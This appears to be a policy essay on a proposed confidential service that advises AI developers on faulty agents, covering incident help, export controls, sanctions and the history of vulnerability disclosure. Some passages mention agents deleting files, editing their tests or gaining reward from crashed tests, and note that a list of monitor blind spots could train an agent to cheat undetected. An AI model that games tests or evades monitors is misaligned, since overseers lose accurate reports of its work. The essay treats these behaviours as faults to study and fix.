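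Containing an incident has the best balance of benefit and risk. If an agent is deleting a customer's files, the adviser can tell the client to cancel its passwords, disconnect it, save the logs and restore the files from a backup. None of this makes the agent better at anything, and the adviser doesn't need to know who trained it or how. Of the six, it is also the closest to what the first CERT did for sites under attack. The benefit may not last, because a client that has stopped its agent will want to start it again and will probably ask next how to repair it.

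Testing identifies a client's problems without fixing them. The main side effect is that developers will work to improve their scores, which is welcome if the score measures honesty and less so if it measures how many websites an agent can build in an hour. Monitoring extends testing into everyday use. AISI looked for cheating in its own tests by having a language model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions and flag suspicious cases. AISI compared the results with examples that people had found by hand, and it treats its counts as minimums because the monitor misses some cases.

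A monitor doesn't make an agent more skilful, but an owner who trusts the monitor may run more agents with fewer people watching them. Someone could also adapt the monitor to search employees' messages for dissent. A list of what the monitor misses is more sensitive than the monitor itself, because a developer could use the list, deliberately or accidentally, to train an agent that cheats without being detected.

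Repairing a model's training takes far more access and skill than adding controls when the model is in use. In Ball and Hackemann's comparison, instructions and filters are cheap and easy to change but have only a superficial effect. Further training has a more lasting effect, but it requires the model's weights, expertise, and moderate to high computing power. Changing the data a model first learns from has the deepest effect, but only a well-funded developer can afford to retrain from scratch. The bookkeeping start-up downloaded its model, so it may need only locked tests and a filter. A developer that accidentally trained its own agent to cheat would need the more intrusive help.

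Tests for dangerous capabilities are risky because a good tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and it helps both people who test models and people who want better ones. Methods that bring out a model's skill in biology or hacking also help both groups. The service could report a result without explaining the method, much as Microsoft now sends some members a written description instead of a proof of concept. But the wrong client could still learn from the result that its model is worth developing as a weapon.

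### What rivals could share

Governments face a similar problem when they consider working on AI safety with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It might also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

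| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

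Verification means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. An evaluation instead looks for facts that nobody may know yet. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation between rivals best, because verification mostly confirms what people have already claimed and protocols mostly record what they already know. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, which people can easily use for other purposes.

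No area gets a rating worse than moderate, but the ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. The paper also leaves out repairing a client's training, which is the riskiest help the service might give. Its results support publishing general advice and shared standards more than they support private consultations.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information in a similar way for government safety institutes. Testing standards, incident definitions and basic testing software go to every institute in an international network. Detailed testing methods are shared case by case, because malicious people could use them to bring out dangerous abilities. Unreleased models and companies' reports of break-ins stay with a few trusted partners. Thurnherr also warns that safety research cannot be cleanly separated from capability research, because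 it makes systems more reliable. She also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two works do not independently support each other.

Verification could still help the service by reducing what an adviser has to see. A client could prove that it had tested the right model without handing the model over. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure environments for testing AI that keep the test data private. These would let the service use sensitive questions without giving them to the client. But they think the mathematical methods for proving how an AI system will behave are far from ready for language models or complex agents. For now, the service would mostly have to trust what a client tells it.

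### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of nuclear safety technology by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how much a helper has to reveal. Much of it concerns permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. A country has good reason to want its enemy's weapons locked, since an unauthorised launch could start a war that neither government wants. But a lock can make it easier to keep weapons ready for use, and explaining how the lock works may reveal how a warhead works.

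Ding compares four cases:

- In the early 1960s the United States shared the idea of the locks with the Soviet Union. Early locks were simple, and Soviet engineers could build their own from a general description.
- In the 1990s it withheld them from China. By then the locks were complex and built deep into the warhead, so useful instructions would have revealed a good deal about its design.
- It also withheld them from Pakistan in the early 2000s, though it provided other help with nuclear security.
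- It did share complex safety and security technology with Russia after the cold war, following years of exchanges between the two countries' weapons scientists.

Ding attributes the difference to how complex the technology was and whether the two sides' scientists already had close ties. Complex technology depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and passes between people working together. Scientists who know one another can share it gradually and learn which questions to avoid.

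Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Russia already had advanced warheads, so the United States risked fewer secrets by helping it than by helping Pakistan. The United States also urgently feared the theft of poorly guarded Russian material. American and Chinese weapons scientists also held exchanges from 1994 until 1999, when these ended amid accusations of Chinese spying. Personal contact may build trust, or it may last only as long as governments already trust each other enough to allow it.

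The recipient also has to trust the provider. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks would contain a secret switch to turn off their weapons. An undisclosed developer could have the same fear about a monitoring tool from the service. Publishing the tool's code would let clients check it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest something similar for verification software, with rewards for anyone who finds a backdoor.

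The advice to lock an agent's tests away is like the early nuclear lock. The service can explain it to anyone in a paragraph, and the client can do the rest. Repairing a reward is more like the later locks. Suppose a client writes that its agent earns one point in training for every test that passes. An adviser who watches the training might notice that the agent also earns a point when a test crashes, which the client never mentioned because it assumed crashes didn't count. A questionnaire would probably miss this mistake, and the adviser might need several days with the code to find it.

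Anonymity makes such work difficult. The adviser can't visit the client, speak to its engineers or judge how careful they are, and every log the client sends makes the client easier to identify. A permanent code name would help, since the same adviser could work with the client for months and see whether it followed earlier advice, though a patient impostor could also follow harmless advice for that long. The service can therefore give anonymous clients general advice, help with containment and tests to run themselves, but it would usually need to know a client's name and purpose before helping to repair its training. The clients with the most dangerous secret projects may need that help most and be the least willing to give a name. The law may also forbid some of this help.

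### Advisers who carry methods between clients

An adviser who spends several days with a client's code also learns what the client does well. Suppose the bookkeeping start-up has found a way to train its agent at a tenth of the usual cost. A month later, the adviser helps another developer with a slow training run and suggests the same method, perhaps without remembering where it came from. The start-up loses its advantage, and the second developer gets a capability gain unrelated to safety.

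*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a proposal on an online forum, starts from invented cases. In one, a researcher working alone discovers a trick that makes a model behave better on new problems. The trick also makes training so fast that a small model on the researcher's own computer beats a much larger commercial one. The researcher wants to tell people who work on safety but has no trusted contacts, and telling the wrong person could greatly speed up AI development.

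The proposal is for a private research library that anyone could add to and few people could read. Access would depend on a reader's employer as well as their seniority, to keep one company's findings from a rival's staff. The author sees little need to guard against kidnapping of readers, because hiring a senior person away from an organisation that works on capabilities would be far easier. Hiring could also threaten the service, because the laboratories could pay its advisers far more than it could.

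Confidentiality agreements may also make readers legally "tainted", meaning that their employers worry about letting them work on anything similar. If a tainted engineer later has the same idea independently, the owner of the original can claim that the engineer stole it. Such disputes are expensive, and in 2018 Uber gave the self-driving car company Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim over secrets that a former Waymo engineer had allegedly taken. An outside expert from a large laboratory might decline to look at a client's code for this reason alone.

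The proposal's author asked about a dozen people in the field about the idea. Some thought it might be useful, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had, and nobody was eager to read submissions and connect researchers. The author expected staff of large organisations to share only what they would have published anyway. A dozen people is a small sample, and they were asked to help run a library rather than offered help with a fault. Still, their answers suggest that a service would have to pay its advisers, and that companies would hold back the details of their best methods.

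Law firms deal with similar conflicts by checking whether a new client is a rival of an existing one, and sometimes by keeping the lawyers involved apart. A small service would find this hard. Suppose it has five advisers and assigns each client to one of them at random. If four of the start-up's direct competitors are also clients, the chance that at least one of them shares its adviser is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^4 \approx 0.59.$$

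The service could avoid this by assigning competitors to different advisers, but it can't tell which of its anonymous clients are competitors. A competitor could even open an account to find out what the advisers have learned from others.

Advisers are useful largely because of their experience with earlier clients, so the service can't simply forbid them to use what they learn. It could instead limit what they carry from one client to the next. After each case, the adviser would write a short note on the fault and the remedy, leave out anything that made the system faster, cheaper or more capable, and let the client check it before other advisers saw it. NASA does something similar with pilots' reports, removing identifying details and keeping the lesson.

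In the start-up's case, the note would record that an agent had edited its tests and that blocking its access to them had stopped this, but it would leave out the cheap training method. Leaving out the method works less well when it is also the remedy, as it would be for the researcher's trick. The adviser would also still know the method. The surest protection is for the adviser never to see it, which is another reason to start with tests that clients run themselves and to ask for code only when those tests have failed to find the fault.

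## Export controls, sanctions and help across borders

When an adviser and a client are in different countries, the code the client sends and the advice the adviser returns may both count as exports. American law matters most because many likely advisers live in the United States and because it also applies to American technology and citizens abroad.

### How advice becomes an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A person exports that information by emailing it abroad, explaining it over the phone to someone abroad, or showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

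Much advice falls outside these rules. They do not control services as such, according to *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. An adviser who tells a client to disconnect its agent probably exports nothing that needs a licence, while one who emails the client a hacking test may be exporting controlled software. Running such a test from a server in the United States is not an export, so the service could avoid some export problems by keeping its tools on US servers. But the client would then have to let the service connect to its system, which would make the client easier to identify.

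Other rules do apply to services. One part of the same regulations forbids Americans from supporting certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies without a licence, even if they contribute only their own know-how. Separate rules on arms exports require Americans to get approval before helping a foreigner design or maintain a weapon. Before answering the state-backed project, an American adviser would therefore need to know whether its agent maintains a weapons system.

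Sanctions are broader still. Americans generally may not provide any service, even a free one, to a person or company on the Treasury's list of blocked parties, or to a company at least half owned by blocked parties. The Treasury can fine people who break this rule unknowingly. Checking a client's name against the list takes seconds, but a service can't do it for anonymous clients. If 1 in 100 anonymous clients were on the list, a service that had advised 70 of them would have about an even chance of having helped at least one blocked party.

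Good intentions offer little defence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. That crime requires the adviser to know what kind of group it is, so an adviser deceived by an anonymous client would probably be safe from prosecution. But exporters are also responsible for what they have "reason to know", and the bureau's guidance tells them not to "self-blind" by avoiding information that might reveal a problem. An anonymous service arranges in advance never to learn who its clients are. A regulator might accept this as a way to protect clients or treat it as self-blinding, and no case seems to have settled the question.

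If the service used a separate organisation to check identities, as described earlier, that organisation could also compare each name with the sanctions lists. This would work for the bookkeeping start-up, but not for a developer that refuses to tell anybody its name. Public guidance is the safest help to offer such a developer, because published information falls outside the export rules and American sanctions law largely exempts it.

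### The dispute over intrusion software

Computer security researchers have already argued with governments about whether this kind of help should need a licence. The argument began with spyware. During the Arab Spring uprisings, which started in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance products to spy on dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya, and campaigners in Britain pressed their government to restrict such sales.

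In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement to add surveillance tools to its export control lists. The arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods each member should license for export under its own law. It cannot force a member to comply. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the members defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring or defeats protections to take data from a device or make it run someone else's instructions.

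The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products used to deliver and operate it, such as the toolkits that companies sell to police and spy agencies, but not the intrusion software itself. They meant to restrict the spyware trade without restricting individual pieces of attack code. But someone who explains how a flaw works so that a vendor can fix it may be sharing the same knowledge an attacker needs to exploit it.

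The United States published its own draft version on 20 May 2015. It covered commercial products for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Officials indicated that sending an exploit abroad, or even giving one to a foreign national, might require a licence. The draft had no exception for security research.

The draft rule drew almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections under three headings: the definitions were too broad and technically inaccurate, the licences would burden legitimate security work, and the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye pointed out that ordinary protective software also changes how other programs run, so it could fit the definition. Researchers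 feared that the controls would cover proofs of concept, which vendors often need before they take a report seriously. Human rights groups, who had wanted controls on spyware, joined the industry in opposing the draft.

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule on intrusion software. In March 2016 the commerce secretary said the United States would try to remove the controls from the Wassenaar list altogether. That December, American negotiators could not persuade the other members even to narrow them. In December 2017, with security experts on the delegation, they succeeded in narrowing them. The members limited the software control to products designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted ordinary software updates. They also excluded technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

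The United States issued a new rule on this basis in October 2021, about eight years after the original decision, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule drew only 12 comments, which suggests that the 2017 changes had met most of the industry's objections.

The governments had serious reasons for wanting controls. Britain and France wanted to keep spyware from governments that used it against their critics. The American rule cites national security and the fight against terrorism, and the bureau argues that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or attacks on networks. It is less clear that the controls worked. The European Union had listed intrusion software since 2015, yet Hinck notes that evidence kept appearing that European companies were selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. Licensing only blocks sales that governments are willing to refuse.

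### What the exclusions cover

Under the American rule, vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with such people to deal with the incident. The recipients, who qualify more by their job than by their nationality, can include a company's network administrators, its software developers or a CERT.

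The exclusion applies to information regardless of who receives it, including a foreign government. Tools come under a separate permission, License Exception ACE, which has more limits. The table shows how the rule treats what an American might share with someone in China who is responsible for fixing the flaw, assuming that no sanction or other restriction applies.

| What the American shares | With a private company | With a government agency |
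|---|---|---|
| Information about developing an attack, to fix a particular flaw | No licence | No licence |
| A tool for delivering or controlling intrusion software, to fix a particular flaw | No licence | Licence |
| The same tool, to improve security in general | Licence, except for some recipients such as banks and hospitals | Licence |
| Published information or software | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

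The new control list covers tools for delivering exploits but not the exploits themselves. The rule also leaves out much of what responders tell one another, such as which products have a flaw, what tactics attackers are using, and whether someone may have broken into a network.

Controlled information still needs a licence if the recipient is not responsible for a repair, or if people share it for general research they don't intend to publish. Training can qualify for the exclusions if it is meant to help people find and fix flaws, but not if it is meant to help them attack. The permission for tools also lapses if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them on a system without its owner's consent.

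One example in the bureau's guide is directly relevant to an anonymous service. A security expert plans to train the incident responders of a partner company in a country on the restricted list, which the rule would normally allow. Then the company mentions that a few government officials and their consultants will attend, and the expert now needs a licence because those officials might receive controlled tools. A service running an online class for anonymous developers could not know whether officials were watching.

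Before the rule became final, researchers asked the bureau to also exclude routine exchanges that do not concern a particular flaw, and information that would help prevent incidents. One company warned that having to check people for government connections would discourage work with foreign researchers. The bureau refused these requests in its final rule (Federal Register, 2022). It accepted that exporters would sometimes have to make such checks, but said that much of the sharing people worried about had never been subject to export controls.

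The exclusions would therefore be a good model for an AI service that helps a known developer with a particular fault, but a poorer one for general training. The service would still have to consider who its clients are.

### What happened to Huawei, Russia and Belarus

The exclusions also don't override restrictions on named companies. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List. A listed company can't receive anything covered by the American export rules without a licence, even ordinary items that wouldn't otherwise need one.

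The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is a worldwide association, registered in the United States, whose members exchange warnings and help one another during attacks. In September 2019 it suspended Huawei's response team because it was unclear whether information members shared with Huawei would count as a restricted export. FIRST said it suspended the team to comply with the law, and did not accuse it of misconduct.

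Soon after the listing, the government issued a temporary licence that let people tell Huawei about flaws in Huawei's own products. When the licence expired in August 2020, the Commerce Department kept a narrow version of this permission. But members of a response network also discuss attackers and flaws in other companies' products. FIRST could not easily separate the permitted warnings from the rest, and it had more to lose by guessing wrong than by excluding one member. It is not clear whether or when FIRST readmitted Huawei.

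The exclusions agreed in 2017 would not have solved this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that information covered by an exclusion falls outside the intrusion-software category and is normally classified as an ordinary item. A company on the Entity List still needs a licence for ordinary items.

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its member teams from Russia and Belarus. This went much further than the Huawei decision because it applied to teams based on their country, whether or not sanctions named them. Some of those teams may have worked closely with their governments, and other members had good reason to worry about where a shared warning might end up. But some presumably protected hospitals and banks, which lost a source of warnings.

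In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed that no state should knowingly harm the computer systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the group's recommendations, which are voluntary.

The norm resembles the protection that armies give to medics, who must stay out of the fighting in return. It protects a team's computers from attack but doesn't require anyone to share information with the team, so neither suspension violated it. The norm applies to teams that a state has authorised, so it might not cover a private AI service, and getting authorisation could make the service look like an arm of that state. The service could still adopt the second half of the norm by promising never to attack a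 client using what it learns.

### Rules that could apply to AI advice

No American export rule seems to cover AI safety advice as a category. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, unless the weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. That month, the Commerce Department also warned that Americans might need a licence to help train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in countries such as China.

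Most of an adviser's work would therefore count as an ordinary item or as no export at all. If the bookkeeping start-up were in Portugal, an American wouldn't need anyone's permission to explain how to keep its tests secure. Advice about hacking would be the most difficult case. A tool for testing whether a model can break into computers may also be a tool for delivering intrusion software. It's an open question whether the control on software for "generation" of intrusion software would cover a model specially trained to write attacks.

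The government's newest rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it can require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or some other countries. The rule is meant to stop people getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips from a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) A few hours of safety tests would probably not count as "significant" computing power. But if the service rented computers for its clients to use, the data centre might want to know who the clients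 were.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website or programming interface, and it would exempt technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

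These controls would restrict what a developer sends to an adviser more than the advice it gets back. A Chinese developer that sent its training code to an adviser in London might be exporting a listed technology, even if it only wanted help finding a fault. It might also break China's rules against giving foreigners details of unpublished software flaws. Letting the adviser test the model through a programming interface would probably carry less legal risk. None of the draft's reported exemptions is for safety work or incident response.

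### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed this to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposal as a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. It left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

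Six days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed they would set up a channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happens, two rivals will be sharing evaluation methods, which Bucknall and colleagues rated riskier to share than standards and protocols.

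EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the agreement Bessent announced afterwards was about keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

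Even a well-run channel would only let one government tell another that something had gone wrong. It wouldn't help a developer in Shenzhen or Ohio fix the problem, as the service is meant to. It might also deter clients from using the service, since they could worry that a fault they described to an adviser in confidence would reach a foreign government as an alert.

The channel has one legal advantage. American export rules have an exception for items sent by the US government or on its behalf, so officials can probably pass on a technical warning that a private adviser would need a licence to send. The service could seek the same exception by working for the government, but it would then lose much of its appeal to anyone hiding from that government and to most clients in China.

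### What an exclusion for AI safety would need to say

Of all these rules, only the ones on intrusion software clearly exclude incident response, and that exclusion would help an AI adviser only when the advice involves hacking. The greater obstacles are the rules about who the client is, such as sanctions, the Entity List and the limits on military work. An exclusion for AI safety would have to apply to those as well. It could read:

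*No licence is required to give information to the people who control an AI system, where the information is necessary to stop, contain or correct a specific harmful fault in that system.*

The phrase "the people who control an AI system" serves the same purpose as "responsible for remediation" in the security rule. It covers both a start-up that runs a downloaded model and the company that trained it. The clause also applies before anyone has been hurt, so that a developer could ask about a near miss, which the definition of cyber incident response does not clearly allow. The clause is limited to a specific fault because a general exemption for "AI safety" would cover almost anything that makes a system more reliable.

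"Correct" is the most dangerous word in the clause, because correcting an agent's training might make a weapon work. For blocked parties and military users, the clause should probably cover only help to "stop or contain" an agent. The adviser could then tell a sanctioned company how to cut off an agent that was attacking a hospital, but not how to make the agent obedient. The clause should also exclude model weights, hacking tools and methods for bringing out dangerous abilities, all of which would still need a licence.

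Humanitarian aid is a precedent for helping people under sanctions. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted it from asset freezes so that aid organisations could work in places controlled by sanctioned groups, and the United States soon issued similar permissions under its own sanctions. Governments accepted that some of the aid might benefit those groups because other people would otherwise starve. Helping to contain a dangerous AI system can also protect outsiders, but an exemption is harder to justify when the recipient created the danger.

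An anonymous service would need one more sentence, protecting an adviser who does not know the client's name as long as the advice stays within these limits and nothing suggests that the client means harm. Governments would want a way to check that these conditions are met. In 2017 the Wassenaar members added a note preserving their right to verify that people use the exclusions properly, and American officials can ask for information about what someone has shared. The service could let officials inspect its advice with identifying details removed, but it could not show them who received it. A government that already distrusts the service would probably find that insufficient, so the narrower exemption for stopping and containing an agent is more likely to become law.

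## Helping someone whose aims are unknown

Even when the law lets an adviser help a stranger, the stranger may be the fraud group. Premise 5 is that the service can avoid aiding people who mean harm, but there is an argument that it can't do this and still be useful. Anyone can pose as a client, and the fraud group would get the same answer as the start-up. The service can therefore safely give a stranger only information that would be harmless for anyone to have, and publishing that information online would reach more people and require no secrecy.

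This argument is nearly right for general techniques. If 5 per cent of anonymous clients mean harm, the chance that at least one of 20 does is $1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. One such client is enough, because they can pass the technique on to anybody. An adviser should therefore not tell a series of anonymous clients anything the service considers too dangerous to publish.

### What a web page cannot do

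The argument is weaker when the advice depends on private facts. If one client's agent earns a point in training whenever a test crashes, knowing this helps that client but almost no one else, and publishing it might identify the client. The service could publish the general lesson, but a developer who is sure that crashes earn no points may read it and never check their own training setup.

Speed matters too. Suppose an agent is deleting another customer's files every ten minutes. If the founder needs five hours to find and understand the right page, 30 customers lose their files, compared with two if an adviser answers within 20 minutes.

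A web page also can't give anyone an expert's attention, which is the service's scarcest resource. Criminals who read a page don't stop others from reading it, but an adviser who spends an afternoon helping the fraud group has less time for the start-up. A hostile client could even waste the advisers' time on purpose. Limiting the hours for each anonymous account would help a little, though a determined client could open several accounts.

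These are reasons to have a service as well as a web page, but they don't make the service safe, since the fraud group would benefit just as much from a quick and correct diagnosis. They do suggest that the service should publish every general answer it can and keep its staff's time for private help with faults in particular systems. Whether to spend that time on strangers depends on how many of them mean harm and how much harm the help would add.

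### The break-even share

Let $b$ be the benefit to everyone, including outsiders, of helping one honest client. Let $m$ be the harm that helping one malicious client adds, and let $q$, which stood for the chance of exposure in the founder's calculation, now be the share of clients who mean harm. On average, helping a client is worth

$$(1-q)\,b - qm,$$

which is positive when

$$q < \frac{b}{b+m}.$$

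If $m$ is nine times $b$, the service does more good than harm as long as fewer than 10 per cent of its clients are malicious. If the two are equal, which might be roughly true for help with containing an agent, the limit is 50 per cent.

Anonymity raises $q$ if malicious developers want it more than honest ones do. Suppose 5 per cent of the developers who ask for help mean harm, and they are twice as likely as the others to insist on anonymity. Their share of the anonymous clients is then

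$$\frac{0.05 \times 2}{0.05 \times 2 + 0.95} \approx 9.5\%,$$

just inside the 10 per cent limit. If they are four times as likely to insist on it, their share is 17.4 per cent, and the same advice does more harm than good. The service would have trouble telling which of these situations it was in.

Screening may not reduce the share of malicious clients enough. Suppose close questioning drives away half of the malicious anonymous clients and a tenth of the honest ones. The malicious share falls from 17.4 to about 10.5 per cent, still slightly over the limit. That is another reason to require a name for the riskier kinds of help. AI companies already treat strangers and known users differently. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as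 Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A single very harmful client can also dominate the average. Suppose that 99 out of 100 malicious clients are petty swindlers, each causing added harm equal to $b$, and that the last causes 10,000 times as much. The average $m$ is then about $101b$, and the break-even share falls to just under 1 per cent. Nobody could estimate how often such clients appear well enough to rely on this calculation. It would be safer to withhold from strangers any help that could contribute to a catastrophe, and use the break-even share for everything else.

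### Estimating the numbers

There seem to be no measurements of $q$ for AI developers, but there is a rough figure for Tor, an anonymity network. In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*, Jardine and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 6.7 per cent of Tor's users on an average day visited hidden services, which they treated as a sign of probable illicit use. The share was 7.8 per cent in politically free countries and 4.8 per cent in unfree ones. The measure is crude, since some hidden services are lawful and much crime happens on ordinary websites. Still, the difference between countries makes sense if people under repressive governments have more legitimate reasons to use Tor. Similarly, $q$ would be lower at a service that many ordinary start-ups used anonymously than at one where anonymity was rare.

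The service could pay people to pose as fraudsters and count how many got past its advisers. To estimate $m$, it could give volunteers a harmless version of a criminal's task, such as building a dummy shop, and compare the results of those who had an adviser's answer with those of volunteers who had only public sources. To estimate $b$, it could choose at random whom to help first whenever it had more requests than it could handle, and check a month later whether those clients had fewer faults than the ones still waiting. The service would learn little from these tests about the rare client who would cause a catastrophe.

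Freely available knowledge lowers both $b$ and $m$, because each counts only what the service adds. If it halves both, the limit stays the same, though less is at stake. The limit changes when one group is better at finding public knowledge. Suppose honest clients would have found half of the help themselves and malicious ones 80 per cent. With $m$ originally nine times $b$, the limit rises from 10 to about 22 per cent. If honest clients would have found 80 per cent and malicious ones half, it falls to about 4 per cent. Security experts have long argued about which case is more realistic.

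### The dispute over publishing flaws

The same argument arose about locks in 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two of the most respected English locks during the Great Exhibition in London and people worried that discussing how he did it would teach burglars. A treatise on locks published two years later replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than honest people could teach them. In the terms used above, this meant that malicious people had already found most of the knowledge that lock owners lacked.

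In its early years, CERT/CC kept a flaw secret until the vendor had a fix, with no fixed deadline, and its advisories said little about how an attack worked. Many system administrators complained that vendors ignored reports for months while intruders traded the same flaws among themselves. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list that became the main place to publish flaws in detail. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that administrators could protect themselves only if they knew what was wrong, and that embarrassment would make vendors act. CERT/CC moved partway towards their position in 2000, when it adopted its 45-day limit.

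In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched a network for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Newspapers carried predictions of a wave of break-ins, which did not come, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Administrators used SATAN to check their own networks, and a response team at the US Energy Department soon released a program that detected when an outsider was scanning them with it. But SATAN only found weaknesses and did not break in.

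Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, goes further. It is a collection of working attacks that a tester can run against a network to show its owner which ones would succeed. An owner who ignores a written warning may well respond to a demonstration. Security companies and criminals both use Metasploit every day. The treatise's reply doesn't entirely cover a tool like this, because a criminal may know that an attack is possible and still lack the skill to carry it out, and Metasploit supplies some of that skill.

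Opponents of full disclosure had a good example in July 2001, when the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It used a flaw that the security company eEye had described in detail a month earlier. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, later called publishing such details "information anarchy". Supporters of disclosure replied that Microsoft had released a patch the day eEye announced the flaw, so the owners of those computers had had a month to install it. Both sides could be right about Code Red, and the average effect of publication can't be judged from one case.

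### What happened to patches and attacks

Economists tried to measure both effects in the 2000s. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after they became public. Disclosure made a vendor 137 per cent more likely to release a patch at any given time, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because of its contacts and analysis. However, CERT/CC chose which flaws to handle, so its influence on vendors is hard to separate from the effect of that selection.

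The effect on attackers was more complicated. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks on honeypots, which are computers set up as bait. They compared secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with one. On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks jumped, presumably because attackers had worked out the flaw from the patch, and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

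Honeypots mostly attract attackers who try every computer they can reach. A spy who uses a secret flaw against one ministry would not show up in these figures, so the figures probably understate attacks that use secret flaws.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), a later study, used data on attacks against real organisations to compare flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. But it did not change the total volume of attacks, according to a Temple University summary of the study. Attackers started sooner and stopped sooner. That is bad for organisations that are slow to protect themselves, and may be neutral or good for fast ones.

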